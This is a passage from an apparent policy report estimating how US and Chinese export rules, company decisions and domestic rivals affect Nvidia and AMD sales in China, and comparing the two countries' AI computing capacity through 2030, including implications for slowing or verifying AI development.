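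AMD can afford to lose sales of this size. Its data center revenue nearly doubled to a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The MI308's highest known quarterly sales were less than 5% of that.

### The halt in November 2026

Nvidia had earned nothing from its H200 licenses when it reported its results for the quarter to April 2026, and in June it had reportedly still not begun shipping the chips to China. Small deliveries had started by mid-July, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), and Nvidia later confirmed shipments in the quarter to July 26.

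Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, or 2% of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion. On November 17, interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had included none in its forecast, according to AsiaOne. Kress didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Nvidia's forecast assumes no revenue from data center processors in China. Its August forecast assumed the same, but Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of them there. The new information was that shipments had stopped. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That 3% margin is $3.9 billion, more than Nvidia's best quarter of H200 sales to China.

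Jensen Huang had lobbied Washington for months to ease the H200 rules, and resigned the week before the announcement. Caixin describes the new management as more cautious about China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the new chair, as saying that national security is causing "major changes in our marketplace". The change in leadership may have contributed to the halt, but Nvidia would have had reasons to stop selling even under Huang, because Washington had filed its rule on remote access to chips only a day earlier and Beijing was still refusing large imports.

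### Four reasons for the lost sales

| Cause | Example | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| US rules | Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell and Rubin chips in China | $30 billion a year or more, if Huang's estimate of demand is right |
| Chinese rules | Beijing admitted few of the H200s that Washington allowed | Up to $16 billion in 2026 |
| Company decisions | Nvidia stopped H200 shipments in November | About $2.4 billion a quarter, if it could have kept selling |
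| Better domestic rivals | DeepSeek serves customers with Huawei chips | Unknown, but probably the smallest so far |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. The $30 billion is roughly the difference between Huang's estimate of Nvidia's potential sales in China and its actual revenue there. In August 2025, Huang said China could be worth $50 billion that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's revenue from China-based customers in fiscal 2026 was $19.7 billion. Huang was lobbying for looser rules, so he had an interest in a high number, but Chinese companies' later orders for more than 2 million H200s make his estimate believable.

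For Chinese rules, the estimate starts from a US allowance of 750,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales implies about 96,000 chips, so about 654,000 went unsold:

654,000 × $25,000 ≈ $16 billion.

This is probably too high, since Nvidia describes its licenses as covering "small amounts". Nvidia says it shipped only a fraction of what the licenses allowed because the Chinese government restricted the sales. It also took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 inventory and related purchase commitments.

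Nvidia's H20 chip shows how hard it is to separate the effects of U.S. and Chinese policy. Washington's license requirement led to a $4.5 billion charge. After Washington began granting licenses, Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under them, because Beijing was by then discouraging purchases.

Nvidia may also have had a commercial reason to stop selling the H200 in China. It has been unable to pass any of the 25% US tariff on to customers. If the tariff applies to the full price, it would cut the gross margin on a chip from Nvidia's usual 75% to about 50%. A company short of parts would rather use them for customers elsewhere. However, Kress didn't offer this explanation, and it applies less to chips that Nvidia had already made.

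Competition from Chinese chips matters most in inference. But H200 servers have tripled in price in mainland China, which would not have happened if most buyers considered Chinese chips equally good.

### What would the 80% share add?

The reported plan averages $59 billion a year. If AI chips take half of the money and foreign suppliers win 20% of the chip budget, they earn

$59 billion × 0.5 × 0.2 = $5.9 billion a year,

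or about $1.5 billion a quarter. If chips take 40% to 60% of the money, the range is $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. Over five years, the central estimate comes to $29.5 billion, about a quarter of what Nvidia earned between August and October 2026 alone.

This is what the quota would leave for foreign companies. Their loss also depends on how much they would have sold without the quota.

| Foreign share of chip spending without the quota | Sales lost per quarter | Compared with Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue |
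|---|---|---|
| 0%, if state-funded sites already exclude foreign chips | None | None |
| 34%, Nvidia's share in the first half of 2026 | $1.0 billion | 0.9% |
| 55%, Nvidia's share in 2025 | $2.6 billion | 2.2% |
| 95%, Nvidia's share before the controls tightened | $5.5 billion | 4.8% |

The real loss is probably close to zero, because state buyers already seem to choose mostly Chinese hardware. The last row is useful mainly as an upper limit, since a loss that large would require both governments to drop their restrictions and Chinese buyers to return to their old buying habits.

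If the 80% covered all of a data center's equipment and not just AI chips, the foreign share of the chip budget could reach 40%. Foreign companies would then earn about $3 billion a quarter, equal to 2.5% of Nvidia's revenue.

If AMD kept its 2025 share of foreign sales, it would earn about $100 million of the $1.5 billion, or slightly more than 1% of its data center revenue. In 2025 it sold at most 4 chips for every 55 from Nvidia.

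### Private companies outside the plan

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are not bound by the reported quota, but they are reportedly moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story of December 2, 2026, carried by AsiaOne, attributes this to four unnamed people.

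Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one of these people said. Two said it might move as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Half of 30 billion yuan is about $2.2 billion, which would cost Nvidia around $550 million a quarter, or 0.5% of its revenue. If Alibaba and ByteDance each moved the same amount, the three companies would move $6.6 billion a year, slightly more than the $5.9 billion that the plan would leave to foreign suppliers. Alibaba's shift could be larger than Tencent's because it plans to spend more on Nvidia hardware overseas.

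None of the companies has settled on an amount. They are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces its November rule on remote access, which threatens the foreign data centers where they use Nvidia chips, mostly in Southeast Asia. Reuters' sources linked the budget changes to this rule, not to Beijing's data center plan.

Chinese companies depend on these foreign sites to train their most advanced models, and the sites account for much of Nvidia's remaining Chinese business. If half of the $11.5 billion in other sales during the first half of fiscal 2027 was for data centers abroad, that would be $2.9 billion a quarter, about twice what the plan would leave to foreign suppliers. The amount could be higher, because Nvidia's China figure leaves out chips that an American or Singaporean cloud company buys and rents to a Chinese customer. But Nvidia could make up for some of the lost sales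 by selling the chips to other customers who want them.

The money that leaves Nvidia won't all reach Chinese chipmakers:

- Tencent may buy more from Enflame, a chip designer it backs, and expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier.
- Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its own unit, T-Head.
- ByteDance plans to spend more on its own designs while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon.

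All of these suppliers have trouble getting enough chips made. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers since the November rule and is generally steering them toward much older processes. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, so some of the Nvidia budget may go unspent.

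### Does leaving China strengthen a rival?

If the restrictions strengthen Chinese chipmakers, as Huang argued, Nvidia could later have to compete with them in other countries. Nvidia also warns in its filings that demand for its products could fall if developers mostly run popular open-source models on competitors' hardware. Many of these models come from China, and those from DeepSeek already run on Huawei's chips.

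The plan may cost Nvidia little because the company already can't meet all the demand for its products. Its revenue rose by $19.6 billion between the quarters ending in July and October 2026, about eight times its H200 sales to China. It raised its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion in the same three months. In August it forecast 70% revenue growth for the next fiscal year and warned of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*. While parts are this scarce, Nvidia can sell most of what China doesn't buy to other customers.

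That argument would weaken if AI spending slowed. Nvidia would then have large supply commitments and no access to a market that once provided about a fifth of its revenue. Huang's concern is also about the longer term, so one or two years of strong sales can't disprove it.

The main question is whether Huawei can sell abroad, and there is little evidence that it does so on a large scale. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement within days. Later that year Huawei reportedly offered a few thousand older Ascends to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, but no deal was confirmed. US officials have warned that using Ascend chips anywhere may violate American export rules, which makes foreign buyers cautious. Huawei can also hardly meet demand at home, so it has few chips to export.

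Even Huawei's total AI chip sales are small compared with Nvidia's. If Huawei makes 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and sells each for $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT, its revenue from them will be $30 billion. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was nearly four times that.

For now, Chinese open-source models may help Nvidia, because users outside China have few Huawei Ascend chips to run them on. Nvidia says demand for these models promotes the use of its products worldwide. Huang's argument would be much stronger if Chinese memory production grew enough for Huawei to export hundreds of thousands of chips a year, which is unlikely before 2028.

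## Would the network close China's computing gap with the United States?

The network would not close the gap. Even if China meets its official target for 2030, the United States would probably have about ten times as much AI computing power, and possibly thirty times. Under assumptions that strongly favor China, the United States would still have four or five times as much. China has an advantage in electricity, but it is short of chips, and cheap power makes up for only a small part of that shortage.

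### How much each country has

Independent researchers usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI put the world's total at about 20 million around the end of 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the total at 17.1 million. The Taiwanese outlet SunMedia reports that Epoch AI credited the United States with about 75% of leading AI capacity at that time, or 15 million of the 20 million.

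ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It counts 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese chips and just over 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Another ChinaTalk writer also arrived at about 2.8 million by estimating the computing needed to train and run Chinese models.

| China's computing power around the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | US lead |
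|---|---|---|
| Official total (1,590 EFLOPS) | 1.6 | 9 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, chips inside China | 1.8 | 8 to 1 |
| Implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | 2.0 | 7.5 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, with chips rented abroad | 2.8 | 5 to 1 |

The 2.0 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that China had smuggled in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of its total. Smuggling is the least certain part of any such count. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors revealed a single large case. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those were all B200s, they would equal nearly 1.6 million H100s, close to the top of Epoch AI's range.

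Most published ratios fall within the table's range. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one, and Dan Wang uses seven to one in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The often repeated ratio of five to one comes from older data, published in May 2025, in which Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's known AI cluster performance and China had 15%. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese data as a lower bound because China discloses so little. Epoch AI's newer count, which tracks chips through customs records and Chinese production, attributes 72% of the computing power added since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China. SunMedia reports that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap was still growing when Bloomberg described the plan.

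The difference is even larger at individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data center has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. By that estimate, Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than half of China's official total for June 2026.

### What the official EFLOPS total leaves out

The United States publishes no official count to compare with China's 2,185 EFLOPS, and American companies often advertise their machines' performance at lower precision. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B300s has 225 EFLOPS at 16 bits, the precision of the Chinese count, but 1,350 at 4 bits. Comparing the 4-bit figure with China's total would make this one cluster appear to have more than half as much computing power as all of China.

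The total also doesn't show how old the machines are. About 3,200 of Nvidia's A100s, which came out in 2020, add as much to it as 440 B300s, but the A100s need far more space and links. SunMedia reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Changes in which machines officials count may have inflated the growth rate. The official total for computing capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, although IDC had forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). The increase equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the combined capacity of all the Chinese AI chips in ChinaTalk's count, so officials probably began counting machines that were already running.

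Both countries' computing totals measure peak speed, so they don't account for idle time. Suppose American operators keep their chips busy 60% of the time and Chinese operators 40%. An American lead of nine to one in installed chips would become 13.5 to one in chips in use. If the network raised China's rate to 60%, the ratio would fall back to nine to one. The network itself can do no more than this to narrow the gap, because connecting data centers adds no chips.

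The official total excludes the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be more than a third of what they can use. They can probably train large models on it, despite ChinaTalk's doubts about the delay between China and the foreign site, because the chips exchange results with one another inside the data center. Chinese companies already train their most advanced models this way. If Washington's November rule cut off all this rented capacity, they would lose more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026.

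### Projections to 2028 and 2030

MIIT's target of 9,800 EFLOPS is equivalent to the computing power of about 9.9 million H100s. If China's computing power grew steadily by 40% a year, it would reach the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s at the end of 2028.

Both American cases below start from 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They add only new Nvidia chips and assume the United States gets 78% of them. In the low case, Nvidia keeps selling 23 million H100-equivalents a year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. In the high case, its output rises to 48 million in 2027 and 100 million in 2028, then stays there. The 2028 figure is Epoch AI's median estimate.

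| End of year | China at its official target | US, low case | Ratio | US, high case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5.1 million | 69 million | 14 to 1 | 148 million | 29 to 1 |
| 2030 | 9.9 million | 105 million | 11 to 1 | 304 million | 31 to 1 |

The high case assumes slower growth than the recent trend. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Both cases are also conservative because they leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design. However, both assume that no old machines are retired.

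Announced construction appears to leave enough capacity for both the low and high cases. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the United States will keep a substantial lead through 2030. Including cooling, a B200 needs about 0.96 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If chips never became more efficient, the low case would take about 100 gigawatts and the high case nearly 300, which is impossible. But Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. If every chip sold from 2027 on matched that efficiency, the high case would need about 80 gigawatts. Little of the 118 gigawatts would then be left over, because ordinary data centers also have to share it.

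The Chinese figures could be too low. According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, the more than 60 very large sites on Epoch AI's list, three of them in China, have 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a world total of about 44 million in July 2026. If China had a tenth of that, it would have 4.4 million, twice its official count. If the official count still misses half of China's chips in 2030, the ratio in the low case falls to about five.

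Faster memory production would have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei alone makes up to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If that output replaced all the growth China's target implies for 2030, China would have about 25 million and the low-case ratio would be 4.2. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of Europe's place in AI, assumes that China's share of the world total rises from about 11% to 15% by 2031. But it measures shares in gigawatts, which overstates China's share of computing because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

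The state program that Bloomberg reported would add between 1,100 and 3,700 EFLOPS over five years. The United States adds the lower amount in three to eleven weeks.

### Electricity, grids and building speed

China has several times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States, as Adamson, Khan and colleagues note in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*. State Grid, the larger of China's two main grid companies, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan in the grid between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development*. At Horinger's efficiency, 9.9 million H100-equivalents would need about 25 gigawatts including cooling, somewhat more than all of China's data centers used on average in 2025. China builds power plants fast enough to meet that demand.

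American developers have more trouble building data centers. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) consider the US lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition. Wu (2026) reports in *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* that anger over electricity prices and disputes about land and other resources have stalled some American and European projects since mid-2026.

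These problems would have to become extreme to erase the US lead. In the low case, the United States has about 33 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Even if it installed no more chips after that, it would still have more than three times China's 2030 target.

China's building speed is also less of an advantage than it seems. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* says China has cheaper labor and faster construction, but Epoch AI finds that buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. Wu reports that in a count covering the first three quarters of 2026, only 13.6% of Chinese computing projects had entered operation, while 71.6% were still in planning and preparation. Some half-finished buildings may be waiting for chips. Wu expects many projects to be delivered in 2027, when Chinese chip supply looks tightest.

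Can cheap power make up for inefficient chips? Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its computers and has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts for each. Adding a fifth for cooling gives 2.5. At 0.4 yuan (5.9 cents) per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity for one H100-equivalent costs

2.5 × 8,760 × $0.059 ≈ $1,290.

An American operator with B200s, paying an assumed 8 cents, would spend

0.96 × 8,760 × $0.08 ≈ $670.

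The Chinese operator pays nearly twice as much for electricity despite the lower price. A local subsidy that halves its bill to about $650 would make the two bills roughly equal.

At the prices Epoch AI assumes, matching the computing power of one Nvidia H100 costs about $40,000 with Huawei's Ascend 950DTs and $17,600 with Nvidia's B300s. Spread over five years, the difference is about $4,500 a year, so even free electricity would not make the Chinese system cheaper. Abundant power lets China use chips that an American developer short of grid connections would reject, but it doesn't increase the supply of those chips.

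### Why are Chinese models only months behind?

Wang estimates that leading American developers are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. That lead is small given that the United States has at least five times China's computing power, and researchers explain it in several ways.

One explanation is that no single developer has a country's whole supply. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. American chips are also used heavily for purposes other than training leading models, such as running cloud services. Parrack compares one leading American developer with one Chinese counterpart and puts the American developer's computing power at only about 3.5 times as much. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments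 can't begin until others finish. Research speed in this example grows roughly with the square root of computing power.

Chinese developers also have less to discover, because they can read published research and train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. Parrack warns that theft of model files or research secrets could erase much of the American lead overnight. Copying helps a developer catch up but does little to help it move ahead, which is consistent with a gap that has remained a matter of months for years.

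Chinese developers may also have goals other than building the leading models. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool for the economy, not artificial general intelligence, which could match people at most intellectual work. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that shortages have pushed developers toward other kinds of progress. These goals explain officials' priorities better than they explain the small gap in model quality, since a developer that cared less about leading models should be further behind.

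The division of chips and copying are probably the most important of these explanations. Both imply that a national gap in computing power affects how much AI a country can run more than it affects the quality of its best model. Parrack expects that the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers as China even if both countries' models were equally good. The revenue gap is already about this large. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although lower Chinese prices account for some of the difference.

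### Wide access or one large cluster?

If concentrating computing power matters most for training, a network that spreads it out is poorly suited to catching up with the United States. Officials promote the network largely as a service for ordinary businesses. Economic Information Daily describes a campaign to make computing affordable for small and medium-sized companies, with "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" where they can buy what they need. That could greatly expand the use of AI in factories and hospitals while doing almost nothing to help develop the next leading model.

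CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls the network China's most ambitious effort to centralize computing resources. Central control over who uses scattered machines would not put them in one place, but it could help a government that wanted to gather them. AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China begins to pool its chips for a single national project. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, so half of them would give such a project 900,000. OpenAI has 5% to 10% of a world total of 20 million, or 1 million to 2 million. China could therefore get close to one American developer, but it would have to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and everyone else.

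No official description of the network mentions such a project. The very large clusters in MIIT's industry plan would suit training better than the network would. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, a private company has already trained a very large model on a single cluster, a task for which the network is poorly suited.

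### Slowing or verifying AI development

Some proposals to make AI development safer depend on America's position in chips. Parrack argues that the United States can afford "pacing", which means deliberately running research on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed while continuing to use AI widely. The argument rests on the nine-to-one lead. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have

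(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

times as much left over for everything else. With a lead of 4.2 to one, the same calculation gives about seven. Pacing would still be possible, but with much less room for mistakes about what China has.

Other proposals need Beijing's cooperation. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* says an American slowdown requires a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for technology to verify agreements between parties that don't trust each other. It also calls for a longer US lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

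A self-sufficient Chinese chip supply would weaken that leverage, because Washington could no longer offer or withhold chips that China needed. It would also make chips harder to count. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can follow them through customs records. A chip that SMIC makes and Huawei installs in Inner Mongolia never crosses a border, so it doesn't appear in those records. To count such chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, or to records that Beijing agreed to share.

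Verification would still be possible without control of the supply. Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling towers to work out when Horinger's buildings began operating, and a cluster large enough to train a leading model is hard to hide. Beijing also counts much of the country's computing power through its national monitoring platform, and could disclose that count under an agreement. Small, scattered sites would be the hardest to check, especially if developers learn to train large models across many of them.

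Washington has some years before it loses this leverage. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to be only about 1% of Nvidia's if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
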